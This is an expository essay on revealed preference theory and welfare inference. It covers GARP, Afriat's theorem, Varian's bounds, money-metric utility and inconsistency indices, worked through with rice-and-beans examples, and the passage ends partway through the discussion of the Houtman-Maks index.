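# Revealed preference and the inference of welfare from inconsistent choices

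## What it means to infer welfare from choices

In revealed preference theory, economists infer what people prefer from what they choose. Welfare economists, who compare policies by how well off they leave people, then use these inferred preferences as a guide to what is good for the people who made the choices. If a commuter takes the train when she could have taken the bus, they conclude that she prefers the train and is better off taking it.

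Inferring welfare from choices involves two inferences, one from choices to a preference and one from that preference to welfare, and economists often make both without separating them. This is straightforward when all of a person's choices fit a single ranking of the options. Often they don't, and then it is unclear which ranking, if any, the economist should use.

### From pleasure to choice

The economists who founded the modern theory of demand in the 1870s explained what people buy by the utility they get from it, by which they meant an amount of felt pleasure or relief from pain. Hands traces what became of this idea in *The Road to Rationalization*. Nobody could observe the feelings, and by the first quarter of the twentieth century the theory had many critics. In the 1930s and 1940s economists kept the assumption that consumers maximise utility, but they reduced utility to a ranking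 from better to worse, with no amounts and no tie to pleasure.

Paul Samuelson thought that this repair did not go far enough. The reformers had replaced utility with indifference, meaning the rates at which a consumer would trade one good for another and feel no better or worse off. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson argued that their own criticism of utility applied to these rates too, since there was no more reason to think introspection could establish how the rates behave than how utility behaves.

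Samuelson's alternative was to begin with purchases. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she has "selected" the first "over" the second, as he put it in 1938; the phrase "revealed preference" dates from the following decade. He required only that her choices be consistent: if she selects A over B, she should not also select B over A. An observer can check this from a record of prices and purchases, without knowing her state of mind. Samuelson hoped this approach would rid the theory of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase the economist Alan Isaac quotes in his lecture notes. Isaac adds that by 1947 Samuelson had come to accept that the old and new approaches could complement each other. Varian (2006), in *Revealed Preference*, surveys the largely empirical research that grew out of the idea.

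Most economists never accepted the radical version, in which "prefers" just means "chooses". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the dominant reading today is again psychological, in which a preference is a state of mind and a choice is evidence of it. Welfare economics needs something like this reading, because if "she prefers the train" means only "she takes the train", it gives no reason to think the train is good for her.

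### Menus, preferences and rankings

A menu is the set of options available to a person on one occasion. In their simplest form, the data of revealed preference theory are a list of menus and the option the person chose from each.

A person's preference relation specifies which options she ranks at least as high as which others. Economists write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". If x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not, she strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. If both hold, she is indifferent between the two, written x ∼ y.

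A relation is complete if it ranks every pair of options, ties included. Someone who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda has an incomplete relation. This differs from indifference, which is a definite judgement that two things are equally good. A relation is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. "Ranking" on its own will mean a relation that is both complete and transitive.

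A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its starting option and contains at least one strict preference, such as x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x. A transitive relation cannot contain a cycle. A utility function, in the modern sense, assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers and ties get equal ones. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 1 represent the same preferences. No utility function can represent a cycle, because an option's number would have to be larger than itself.

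### The inference from choice to preference

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish a person's mental preferences (her attitudes to the options) from her behavioural preferences (the ranking that would reproduce her choices). An economist who infers mental preferences from behavioural ones assumes that the person sees the same options as the economist does, that some ranking reproduces her choices, and that this ranking matches her mental preferences. Choice data can test whether such a ranking exists, but they are not enough to settle the other two assumptions, both of which can fail.

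Suppose someone receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order. He ignores the contents and picks A because he prefers whichever file is on top. An observer who describes the options as candidates, rather than as positions in the pile, will wrongly conclude that he thinks A is the better candidate.

Rubinstein and Salant give a more extreme case. Suppose we could measure exactly how happy each option would make a person, and he behaves as if to minimise this measure, perhaps because he follows a bad rule of thumb. His choices would fit a ranking perfectly, but that ranking would be the reverse of his own. Consistency is therefore weaker evidence about welfare than it looks, because a person can pass every test of it and still choose badly by his own standards.

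Apparent inconsistency can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays for tea at a friend's house rather than going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. He seems to have contradicted himself, since he first chose tea over going home and then went home when tea was still on offer. But he learned something about his friend from the second offer, and tea with that friend is no longer the same option. Beliefs matter in the same way for larger decisions. A student picks a degree based on what she thinks it will lead to, and if she is wrong about that, her choice is a poor guide to how she values the outcomes.

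People also have preferences that none of their choices reveal. Rubinstein and Salant consider a game in which two players each choose action a or action b. Both players like it best when both play a, next best when both play b, and least when their actions differ. An observer who watches one player can learn that she prefers matching to not matching, but not that she prefers matching on a to matching on b. She never chooses between those two outcomes, because she doesn't control the other player's action. But an economist who says the players would be better off if both switched from b to a relies on that preference.

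### The inference from preference to welfare

Even if the economist has identified a person's preferences correctly, inferring her welfare from them requires the further assumption that she is better off when she gets what she prefers.

On one theory, welfare is the satisfaction of a person's wishes, so getting what she prefers makes her better off by definition. This is not true by definition if welfare consists of material conditions such as food, shelter and health care, or of a mental state such as happiness. Even people who favour the wish-based theory usually want to exclude wishes that are misinformed, self-defeating or malevolent. But if somebody other than the person concerned decides which wishes count, the theory becomes paternalistic.

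Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, gives a simple counterexample to the unfiltered version. A person can, without being irrational, prefer to suffer some harm in place of someone else. If he then suffers it, he gets what he prefers but is worse off.

Fanciullo traces the problem to an ambiguity in the word "prefer", starting with an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. In one sense she preferred the water, since she chose it after taking everything into account, including her promise. In another sense she preferred the wine she gave up. Fanciullo calls preferences of the first kind "behavioural" and those that reflect only what attracts or repels a person "genuine". On this account, choices are a guide to behavioural preferences, but welfare depends on genuine ones.

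If this is right, no definition of "preference" lets an economist safely infer both preference from choice and welfare from preference. If the word covers everything that moves a person to act, including duty, concern for others and views about justice, the first inference is secure but the second is doubtful. If it covers only what benefits the person herself, the inference from choice to preference becomes the doubtful one instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches much the same conclusion.

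In practice economists mostly accept the risk. Apesteguia and Ballester observe in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* that part of the standard model's appeal is that the ranking that explains a person's choices also seems a natural tool for judging her welfare. This seems reasonable for someone buying fruit for her own breakfast. The approach is also still productive. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) study one of the field's oldest questions, whether an allocation of goods is Pareto optimal, using only data on people's past choices. An allocation is Pareto optimal if no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. They prove that an allocation is Pareto optimal for some utilities consistent with those choices exactly when it is efficient for an incomplete relation that they build from revealed preferences and convexity (roughly,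 a taste for mixtures over extremes). But this result is useful only if such utilities exist.

### Four choices that fit no ranking

They do not for the following small data set, in which a person chooses among three options, x, y and z, from four menus.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {x, y} | x |
| {y, z} | y |
| {x, z} | z |
| {x, y, z} | x |

No ranking without ties produces these choices, because none of the three options could be at the top. If x were at the top, she would have taken x from {x, z}, but she took z. If y were at the top, she would have taken y from {x, y}, but she took x. If z were at the top, she would have taken z from {y, z}, but she took y.

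That argument uses only the three pairs, but the choice from the full menu adds a separate conflict. She chooses x when all three options are available, but switches to z when y, which she had not chosen, is removed. This violates the condition that Rubinstein and Salant call independence of irrelevant alternatives. A choice function (a rule that picks one option from every menu) fits a ranking without ties if and only if it meets this condition. For purchases at market prices, the corresponding test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if a well-behaved utility function fits them.

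We rule out ties because indifference could explain away any inconsistency. A person who is indifferent among all the options may pick anything from any menu, and Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that total indifference is compatible with every possible record of purchases. To learn anything from the four choices, we have to read each as firm, meaning that she takes this option from this menu and would not take another.

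The revealed preference relation that an economist infers from the choices also depends on which menus are included. The pairs alone give the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x. A common alternative counts x as at least as good as z if she takes x from at least one menu that contains z. Then x and z are tied, because she takes z from the pair and x from the full menu, while x ≻ y and y ≻ z still hold. The relation is still not transitive, since x ≻ y and y ≻ z would require x ≻ z.

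Such data can come from following one procedure throughout, not only from carelessness. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first strikes out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another on the menu, and then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Let x have five stars at $200 a night, y four stars at $100, and z three stars at $120. The first step therefore strikes out z whenever y is available, and never strikes out x or y. Suppose her second rule favours x over y and z over x. From {x, y} she takes x. From {y, z} she strikes out z and takes y. From {x, z} she strikes out nothing and takes z. From all three, she strikes out z and takes x over y. These are the four choices in the table.

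The same three pairwise choices can arise for a quite different reason. Suppose three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. A shopper prefers box x to box y only because she likes its red ball better, and she is indifferent between their other balls. She prefers y to z only for its green ball, and z to x only for its blue ball. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, cites laboratory experiments that found cycles like this in choices between risky prospects and between outcomes at different dates.

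### Which ranking should an adviser act on?

Suppose an adviser must pick whichever of the three options is best for this person. She chose x from the full menu, which is a reason to pick x. But when offered only two options, she chose z over x, y over z, and x over y. So whichever option the adviser picks, there is another that she chose over it.

The adviser might reply that the cycle itself is bad for her and that she should eliminate it. The well-known money pump argument supports this reply. Suppose she owns x and will pay ten cents for any swap to something she prefers. A dealer sells her z for x, then y for z, then x for y. She has x again and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. The argument assumes that she will always pay for the next swap regardless of her earlier ones, which is open to dispute. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that she would do well to break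 the cycle, not which of the three preferences she should change.

Nishimura supposes that the person has a complete and transitive preference relation, and that mistakes in choosing distort what an observer sees. At least one of the four choices is then a mistake, but an observer can't tell which from the choices alone. The traveller may have chosen z over x by mistake because, without y available, she didn't notice that z was poor value. Or she may like z best and be misled by her habit of ruling out hotels by stars and price.

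One response to inconsistent choices is to find the ranking closest to them and treat the choices that don't fit it as errors, as Apesteguia and Ballester do. Nishimura keeps only the comparisons that nothing else in the data contradicts and leaves the other pairs unranked. An economist who knows something about how people make mistakes can instead model those mistakes and use the model to infer preferences from choices. Some economists stop looking for a true ranking because there may not be one.

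## From purchases to a ranking and to welfare bounds

Inconsistency is easy to see in menus of three options, but much of the data on choice comes from shopping. A household's menu is every bundle of goods it can afford, given its budget and the prices it faces. An economist sees only the bundle the household bought, and the household may never face the same menu twice.

Even so, an economist can check whether any ranking explains the purchases and, if one does, put limits on how well off the household would be in unobserved situations. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to do this without assuming a particular formula for utility. His 2006 survey organises the subject around four questions: whether any utility function could have produced the purchases (consistency), whether one of a particular kind could have (form), what the purchases reveal about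 the preferences behind them (recoverability), and what the person would buy on a new budget (forecasting). Welfare conclusions depend mostly on consistency and recoverability.

### Reading preferences off prices

Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans. In March rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and she buys 6 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, written (6, 2), for $10. In April the prices are $2 and $1, and she buys (2, 3) for $7.

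At March prices, (2, 3) would have cost her $8, which is $2 less than she spent on (6, 2). She bought (6, 2) when she could have afforded (2, 3), so (6, 2) is directly revealed preferred to (2, 3). Her April purchase of (2, 3) does not reveal the opposite preference. At April prices, (6, 2) would have cost $14, twice what she spent, so she may have passed it over only because of the price.

Let xₜ be the bundle a person buys on occasion t and pₜ the prices she faces, so that any bundle x costs pₜ·x. Then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to x if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x, meaning that x cost no more than what she bought. If x cost strictly less, the revealed preference is strict. The strict case also requires local non-satiation, the assumption that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another she likes more. If she could have bought x with money left over, she could also have afforded a nearby bundle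 that she likes more than x. She chose xₜ instead, so she likes xₜ at least as much as that bundle and therefore strictly more than x.

If x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₂, and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ is revealed preferred to x₃, even if the consumer could not afford x₃ when she bought x₁. The transitive closure of the direct relation contains all the direct comparisons and every comparison that follows from chaining them in this way.

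### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

Samuelson originally required that no two different bundles each be directly revealed preferred to the other. This requirement is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), and the rice-and-beans shopper satisfies it.

WARP compares purchases only in pairs, so it can miss a contradiction that appears only across three purchases. In the next example, lentils are also for sale, and a different shopper spends $2 a month as follows.

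| Month | Rice | Beans | Lentils | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | $2 | $1 | $3 | 1 kilo of rice |
| June | $3 | $2 | $1 | 1 kilo of beans |
| July | $1 | $3 | $2 | 1 kilo of lentils |

In May she buys rice although beans are cheaper, in June beans although lentils are cheaper, and in July lentils although rice is cheaper. No two of these purchases conflict, because each month the third good costs $3 and she cannot afford a kilo of it. But together the three purchases form the same cycle as the pairwise choices between x, y and z.

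The strong axiom (SARP), which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, rules out cycles of any length. But it is too strict for someone who is indifferent between options. Suppose a shopper thinks two equally priced brands of rice are identical, and buys one this week and the other the next. Each brand was affordable when she bought the other, so she violates SARP, though she has done nothing odd. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that SARP is the right test only for someone who has a single best bundle on every budget.

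The generalized axiom (GARP) allows ties of this kind. It requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₜ did not cost strictly less than xₛ when the person bought xₛ (pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ). The buyer of two brands passes because neither brand was ever cheaper than the other. The lentil buyer fails because her rice is revealed preferred to her lentils through beans, but rice cost half as much as lentils in July, when she bought the lentils.

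With only two goods, it is enough to check pairs of choices rather than longer chains. Dziewulski and colleagues note that in this case a version of WARP that allows ties is equivalent to GARP.

### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat proved the theorem that ties GARP to utility functions in 1967. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, recount that Afriat called his condition cyclical consistency, and that Varian renamed it GARP and helped to make the argument more transparent. For any finite record of prices and purchases, these four statements are equivalent:

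1. Some complete, transitive and locally non-satiated preference relation explains the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases.

If a utility function explains the purchases, they must satisfy GARP. A violation of GARP is a cycle of bundles in which the person bought each bundle when she could afford the next, so each gives at least as much utility as the next. At least once in the cycle, the next bundle was strictly cheaper than the one she bought, so its utility must be strictly lower. Utility would then have to fall around the cycle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

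The inequalities in the third statement, known as the Afriat inequalities, show why GARP is also sufficient. The number uₜ stands for the utility of the bundle xₜ, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain that λₜ can be read as the extra utility that one more dollar would bring on occasion t. Each inequality then limits the gain in utility from xₜ to xₛ to at most λₜ times the extra dollars that xₛ would have cost at the prices of occasion t.

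The rice-and-beans shopper's purchases give two inequalities. At March prices (2, 3) costs $2 less than (6, 2), so u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁. At April prices (6, 2) costs $7 more than (2, 3), so u₁ ≤ u₂ + 7λ₂. Both inequalities hold when u₁ = 3, u₂ = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

Dziewulski and colleagues give a method for finding such numbers whenever GARP holds. It starts with the bundles that have nothing strictly above them in the revealed ranking and gives them utility 0 and multiplier 1. It then works downwards, giving each new bundle the highest utility, up to 0, that the inequalities from the bundles above it allow. The new bundle's multiplier must be at least 1 and large enough that the inequalities running the other way also hold. GARP is needed only for bundles on the same level, where it guarantees that when the person bought one of them, none of the others was strictly cheaper. Here (6, 2) gets utility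 0 and (2, 3) gets −2, both with multiplier 1. Adding 3 to each utility gives the solution above.

These numbers belong only to the two bundles she bought. To extend them to every bundle, let each purchase set a ceiling on utility, and take the lowest ceiling:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

For r kilos of rice and b of beans, the March purchase sets the ceiling r + 2b − 7 and the April purchase sets 2r + b − 6. So U(6, 2) is 3, the smaller of 3 and 8, and U(2, 3) is 1, because both ceilings equal 1 there. Any bundle she could afford in March has r + 2b ≤ 10 and so a utility of at most 3, which (6, 2) reaches. Any bundle she could afford in April has 2r + b ≤ 7 and so a utility of at most 1, which (2, 3) reaches. The function therefore explains both purchases.

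The theorem also shows that whenever any locally non-satiated preference explains the data, a concave utility function does too. Concave utility implies convex preferences, meaning a taste for mixtures, so no record of purchases at fixed prices can show that a person lacks this taste. Several of the welfare results below rely on convexity.

### Running the test

Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, set out the procedure that Varian proposed. It has three steps.

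The first step is to make a table with a row and a column for each of the T purchases. The entry in row t, column s is 1 if xₛ cost no more than xₜ when the person bought xₜ, and 0 otherwise. For the lentil buyer, the rows are 1 1 0 for May, 0 1 1 for June and 1 0 1 for July.

Next, Stephen Warshall's algorithm computes the transitive closure. It takes each purchase k in turn as a possible link and writes a 1 in row i, column j wherever row i has a 1 in column k and row k has a 1 in column j. With May as the link, the July row gains a 1 in the June column, because her lentils are revealed preferred to her rice and her rice to her beans. With June as the link, the May row gains a 1 in the July column. With July as the link, the June row gains a 1 in the May column, and the table is full. The algorithm takes about T³ steps for T purchases, or 125,000 for fifty, which is trivial for a computer.

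The last step is to check every 1 in the finished table. The purchases violate GARP if, for any 1 in row t, column s, xₜ cost strictly less than xₛ on occasion s. The lentil buyer's purchases violate it because the table has a 1 in the May row under July, and in July rice cost $1 while she spent $2.

An economist can instead use a computer to solve the Afriat inequalities directly, since they are linear in the unknowns. Crawford and De Rock point out that this also produces estimates of the utility levels.

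Another shopper faces the same March and April prices for rice and beans but buys (3, 3.5) in March and (4, 2) in April, spending $10 each time. At March prices (4, 2) would have cost $8, and at April prices (3, 3.5) would have cost $9.50. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so she fails the revealed preference test. The Afriat inequalities also have no solution for her choices. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 0.5λ₂, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 0.5λ₂, which is impossible when the multipliers are positive.

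Violating GARP doesn't always mean that a person chose badly. GARP assumes that people can buy goods in any quantity, and Dziewulski and colleagues show what happens when they can't. Suppose two goods are sold only in whole units, at $3 and $2 on one day and $2 and $3 on the next, and a customer buys one unit of the more expensive good each day. He violates GARP, but he may not care which good he has as long as he has one. The dollar he would have saved buys nothing in this market, so given those preferences he loses nothing. If he could spend the dollar on something else that is sold in any amount, this explanation would fail and GARP would be the right test again.

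Economists often want to know the form of a person's utility function as well, because their models usually assume a special one. A common choice is homothetic utility, under which someone who prefers one bundle to another still prefers it when both are doubled. Another is separable utility, under which, for example, a person's ranking of foods does not depend on how many clothes she has. These assumptions have their own, stricter tests. Crawford and De Rock observe that if purchases pass GARP but fail the test for a special form, the problem is the assumed form, not the person's rationality. In welfare work, assuming the wrong form can make a consistent person seem inconsistent.

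### What the purchases say about other bundles

The utility function built above is only one of many that fit. With both multipliers equal to 1, the Afriat inequalities allow u₁ − u₂ to be anything from 2 to 7. If u₁ = 8 and u₂ = 1, the March ceiling becomes r + 2b − 2 and the April ceiling stays at 2r + b − 6. The new function explains both purchases just as well, but it reverses the ranking of (2, 3) and (5, 1). The original gives them utilities of 1 and 0, while the new one gives them 1 and 5.

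An economist therefore shouldn't infer welfare from just one fitting function. Varian looks for comparisons that hold for all of them. For a given bundle, he defines a revealed-preferred set of bundles that must be better and a revealed-worse set of bundles that must be worse. The indifference curve through the bundle, which joins all the bundles as good as it, must lie between the two sets.

For (2, 3), anything that would have cost less than $7 in April is worse, and anything that contains more of both goods than (2, 3), (6, 2) or some mixture of the two is better. For instance, (4, 2.6) is better than (2, 3), although it has fewer beans, because it beats the half-and-half mixture (4, 2.5). The bundle (5, 1) lies in the gap between these two sets.

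To rank a bundle she never bought, such as (3, 3), Varian uses supporting prices, the prices at which she could have bought the bundle without violating GARP. In March she could have afforded (3, 3), for $9, but she chose (6, 2). If beans cost at least three times as much as rice, (6, 2) would cost no more than (3, 3), and buying (3, 3) would contradict her March choice. At any supporting prices, then, beans cost less than three times as much as rice. At all such prices (2.5, 3.1) is cheaper than (3, 3), so if she bought (3, 3) she would be turning down (2.5, 3.1) with money to spare. (3, 3) is therefore better for her than (2.5, 3.1), although she has never bought either.

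Chambers and Echenique derive such comparisons differently and show exactly which ones hold. For example, mixing one part (6, 2) with six parts (2.5, 3.1) gives roughly (3, 2.94). Since (6, 2) is strictly better than (2.5, 3.1), a person with a concave utility function also prefers the mixture to (2.5, 3.1). The bundle (3, 3) contains at least as much of everything as the mixture, so it is better than (2.5, 3.1) too. They prove that every concave, increasing utility function that fits the data ranks one bundle strictly above another if and only if that ranking can be derived in this way, from revealed preferences and mixing.

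The supporting-price argument also assumes a taste for mixtures, or convexity, which is reasonable for groceries. The argument requires prices at which the shopper would buy (3, 3), and a shopper who likes mostly rice or mostly beans, but not a balance, might not buy it at any prices. She could prefer (2.5, 3.1) to (3, 3) and still make the same two purchases, and by Afriat's theorem no further purchases at fixed prices could settle the matter.

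With two purchases, the gap between the sets is wide. Crawford and De Rock answer the complaint that revealed preference therefore lacks "bite" by noting that the gap narrows as observations accumulate and closes in the limit. In *Homothetic Preferences Revealed*, Heufer and Hjertstrand (2017) use a richer record, from an experiment by Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits in which 76 people each divided money between themselves and somebody else fifty times. The amount the other person received for each dollar given up varied, which changed the relative price of the two payoffs. After adjusting for small inconsistencies and assuming homothetic preferences, Heufer and Hjertstrand could draw fairly tight bounds. Of the four people they picture, one was almost perfectly selfish, one cared about the total, one came close to maximising the smaller payoff, and one balanced equality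 against the total.

Even tight bounds describe preference, which can differ from welfare, because the sets recover whatever ranking guided the choices, including any concern for the other person. For the participant who tried to raise the smaller payoff, a larger payment to a stranger counts as an improvement.

Economists use the same reasoning to forecast purchases. Suppose rice and beans both cost $1 and the original shopper has $6 to spend. She could buy (2, 3) for $5, so whatever she buys will be strictly revealed preferred to (2, 3). It therefore can't be anything she turned down in April in favour of (2, 3), which rules out every way of spending $6 that includes a kilo of rice or less. An economist can predict that she will buy more than one kilo of rice, but can't predict the amount more precisely.

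### A dollar bound on welfare

Policymakers usually need a number, such as how much money would compensate a person for a tax that changes prices. Money-metric utility measures her welfare in dollars, as the least she would have to spend, at some fixed prices, to be as well off as she is with a given bundle.

Suppose the price of rice goes to $1 and the price of beans to $5. The shopper's April bundle, (2, 3), would now cost $17, so $17 would be enough to keep her as well off as before. But she has also revealed that she prefers (6, 2) to (2, 3), and (6, 2) costs only $16 at the new prices, so $16 is enough.

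This is Varian's upper bound on money-metric utility in its most practical form. It is the cost, at the new prices, of the cheapest bundle in the record that is revealed preferred to the one in question, counting that bundle itself if she bought it. Varian originally defined the bound over the whole revealed-preferred set, which contains infinitely many bundles. Heufer and Hjertstrand credit Vicki Knoblauch with showing in 1992 that the simple rule gives the same answer, and that the same data cannot justify a smaller upper bound. An official could not promise, from her purchases alone, that $15.50 would be enough.

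But $16 may be far more than she needs. Under the utility function built first, 8 kilos of rice and no beans would be exactly as good for her as (2, 3), and would cost $8. Under the alternative with u₁ = 8, 3.5 kilos of rice would be enough, and would cost $3.50. She can't need less than that, because any cheaper bundle would be among those she rejected in April. An official can infer from the purchases that the right compensation is between $3.50 and $16.

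Stronger assumptions narrow the range. If the shopper's tastes are homothetic, then with $8 in March she would have bought 80 per cent of what she bought with $10, which is (4.8, 1.6). She could have bought (2, 3) for the same $8, so (4.8, 1.6) is at least as good as (2, 3). It costs $12.80 at the new prices, and this becomes the new upper bound. Heufer and Hjertstrand recommend this tightening where an economist can justify the assumption. The $3.20 reduction comes almost entirely from the assumption, because the two purchases are compatible with homothetic tastes but do little to support them, and people who get richer commonly change the mix of what they buy.

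By the ranking her choices reveal, the bound implies that $16 at the new prices can buy the shopper something at least as good as what she had in April. An economist can conclude this without guessing her utility function. But the bound is one-sided, so if she received $14, the economist could not conclude that she was worse off.

Money-metric utility ranks a person's bundles correctly, but the sizes of the differences between bundles depend on the prices used to measure them. Under the first utility function, moving from (2, 3) to (6, 2) is worth $2 to the shopper if rice costs $1 and beans $5, but $1.33 if both cost $1, and neither figure is more correct.

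Comparisons between people are harder still. If one person's money-metric utility is $16 and another's is $20, the second isn't necessarily better off, since he may be ill and need more to live equally well. Their purchases don't provide a common scale for comparing them. Economists have still often added money metrics across people to judge policies. Schlee and Khan (2022), in *Money Metrics in Applied Welfare Analysis*, recount that the tool lost favour after critics argued that adding them leads to inegalitarian recommendations. One reason, which Heufer and Hjertstrand take from Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, is that money-metric utility is generally not concave unless preferences are homothetic. An extra dollar's worth of goods can then add more to the measure for somebody who already has a lot, so maximising the total would direct goods to that person.

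Schlee and Khan partly defend the sum of money metrics. They prove that if the reference prices are ones at which competitive markets clear, the resulting market allocation maximises the sum, even when no preference relation can explain people's demand. Such allocations can be equal or unequal, which weakens the charge that the sum always favours inequality. But because the sum at those prices is maximised by whatever distribution the market produced, it is little help in judging which distribution is better.

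### Judging efficiency from choices alone

Pareto optimality, or efficiency, involves no comparisons between people, but the usual test for it requires everyone's utility function. Chambers and Echenique's theorem replaces these functions with a relation built from people's choices.

Let Ann be the original rice-and-beans shopper. Bob once faced prices of $1 for rice and $5 for beans and bought (4, 2) for $14, when (8, 1) would have cost $13. Suppose that Ann now has (2, 3) and Bob has (8, 1). Together they have 10 kilos of rice and 4 of beans, which could instead be divided to give Ann (6, 2) and Bob (4, 2). Each has revealed a strict preference for the bundle they would then receive over the one they have now, so the present allocation is wasteful under any utility functions that fit the data.

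This example uses only direct comparisons. In the general definition, an alternative also counts as better for a person if it is a mixture of bundles that are revealed preferred to what she has. Each bundle may be revealed preferred directly or through a chain of comparisons, and at least one must be strictly revealed preferred. One allocation empirically dominates another if it uses no more of any good, is at least as good for everybody in this sense, and is strictly better for somebody. If no allocation dominates the present one, some utility functions fit everyone's choices and make the present allocation efficient.

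The theorem is therefore much more useful for rejecting allocations than for approving them. A planner who finds that an allocation is dominated knows that it is inefficient, but otherwise knows only that it could be efficient, and with little data almost any allocation could be. If one of two people has no recorded choices, the data may not rule out any division of the goods.

A planner also can't combine such verdicts freely. Chambers and Echenique give a two-good example in which person 1 has no purchase record and person 2's purchases show that she finds (0, 4) as good as (1, 2), and (4, 0) as good as (2, 1). In one allocation, person 1 has (1, 0) and person 2 has (0, 4). For this to be efficient, a single set of prices must support both people's bundles, and person 2's indifference implies that at those prices a unit of good one costs at least twice as much as a unit of good two. Person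 1 then holds (1, 0) when (0, 1) is cheaper, so he must prefer (1, 0). In the other allocation, person 1 has (0, 1) and person 2 has (4, 0), and by the same argument with the goods reversed, he must prefer (0, 1). Either allocation could therefore be efficient, but no single preference of person 1 makes both efficient.

### When the purchases fail the test

All these results require purchases that satisfy GARP, so they give no guidance about the shopper who bought (3, 3.5) and (4, 2). No prices can support any bundle for this shopper, because an additional purchase never removes a contradiction between earlier ones. A bundle counts as revealed worse than another if it is worse at every supporting price. When there are no supporting prices, this condition holds trivially, and every bundle counts as both better and worse than every other.

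The simple rule for the money-metric bound is more dangerous because it still produces a number. With rice at $1 and beans at $5, (3, 3.5) costs $20.50 and (4, 2) costs $14. Each is revealed preferred to the other, so the rule assigns $14 to both. An official who used it would treat the two bundles as equally good, although each time she paid extra to get one rather than the other. No increasing utility function fits her purchases, so there is no money-metric utility for the $14 to bound.

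Real records often contain violations like this. Heufer and Hjertstrand deal with them by counting a purchase as evidence of preference only if the alternative was cheaper by some margin, an idea that also underlies the efficiency indices economists use to measure inconsistency. For this shopper, a margin of slightly more than 5 per cent removes the violation. It excludes her April choice, in which she passed up a saving of 50 cents on $10, but keeps her March choice, in which she passed up a saving of $2. That leaves (3, 3.5) ranked above (4, 2). Anyone who acts on that ranking assumes that the choice with less money at stake was the mistake, which her purchases alone cannot confirm.

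## Measuring how far choices depart from consistency

GARP is a pass-or-fail test. The shopper who bought (3, 3.5) and (4, 2) fails it, and so would someone who paid double for the worse bundle every week. Economists have proposed many indices to measure how far each person's choices depart from consistency.

The indices matter for welfare in two ways. If an index shows that a person's choices are nearly consistent, an economist may feel safe ignoring the few that don't fit. Some of the indices also identify a ranking that fits the remaining choices as they count the ones that don't fit. An economist might then take that ranking to be the person's true preferences.

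### Four measures for one shopper

The shopper spent $10 each month. These are the costs of her two bundles at each month's prices:

| | (3, 3.5) | (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| March | $10, bought | $8 |
| April | $9.50 | $10, bought |

Sydney Afriat proposed the first efficiency index in the early 1970s. To find it, an economist shrinks every budget to a fraction e of its size. A purchase then counts as evidence that the person preferred it to another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than e times what the person spent. At e = 1 this is the ordinary test, and at e = 0 any purchases pass. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the person's purchases pass.

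Her March purchase is revealed preferred to (4, 2) as long as 10e is at least 8, and her April purchase is revealed preferred to (3, 3.5) as long as 10e is at least 9.5. The contradiction requires both rankings, so it disappears once e falls below 0.95, which is her index.

Economists usually read this as a waste of 5 per cent of her budget, which assumes that her mistake was the less costly one, in April. If the mistake was in March, she wasted at least a fifth of her budget.

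A single number for the whole record also doesn't show which purchases cause the inconsistency. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, gave each purchase its own index. He first finds the bundle that would have cost least at the time among those revealed preferred to the one the person bought, and divides its cost by what she spent. This gives 0.8 for March and 0.95 for April. But only one of these budgets needs to shrink, since breaking a cycle at one point is enough. Varian's refined method starts with every index at 1, lowers only the one that needs the smallest cut to break a cycle, and repeats until no cycles are left. The shopper's refined indices are 1 for March and 0.95 for April.

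Martijn Houtman and J. A. Maks suggested in 1985 that economists look for the largest consistent set of purchases. The index is the share of all purchases that this set contains. If a shopper's two purchases are each consistent alone but not together, the largest set contains one of them and the index is 0.5. The method doesn't show which one to keep. As Varian objected, it also ignores the size of violations, because it discards a purchase whether it violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) by a cent or by half the budget.

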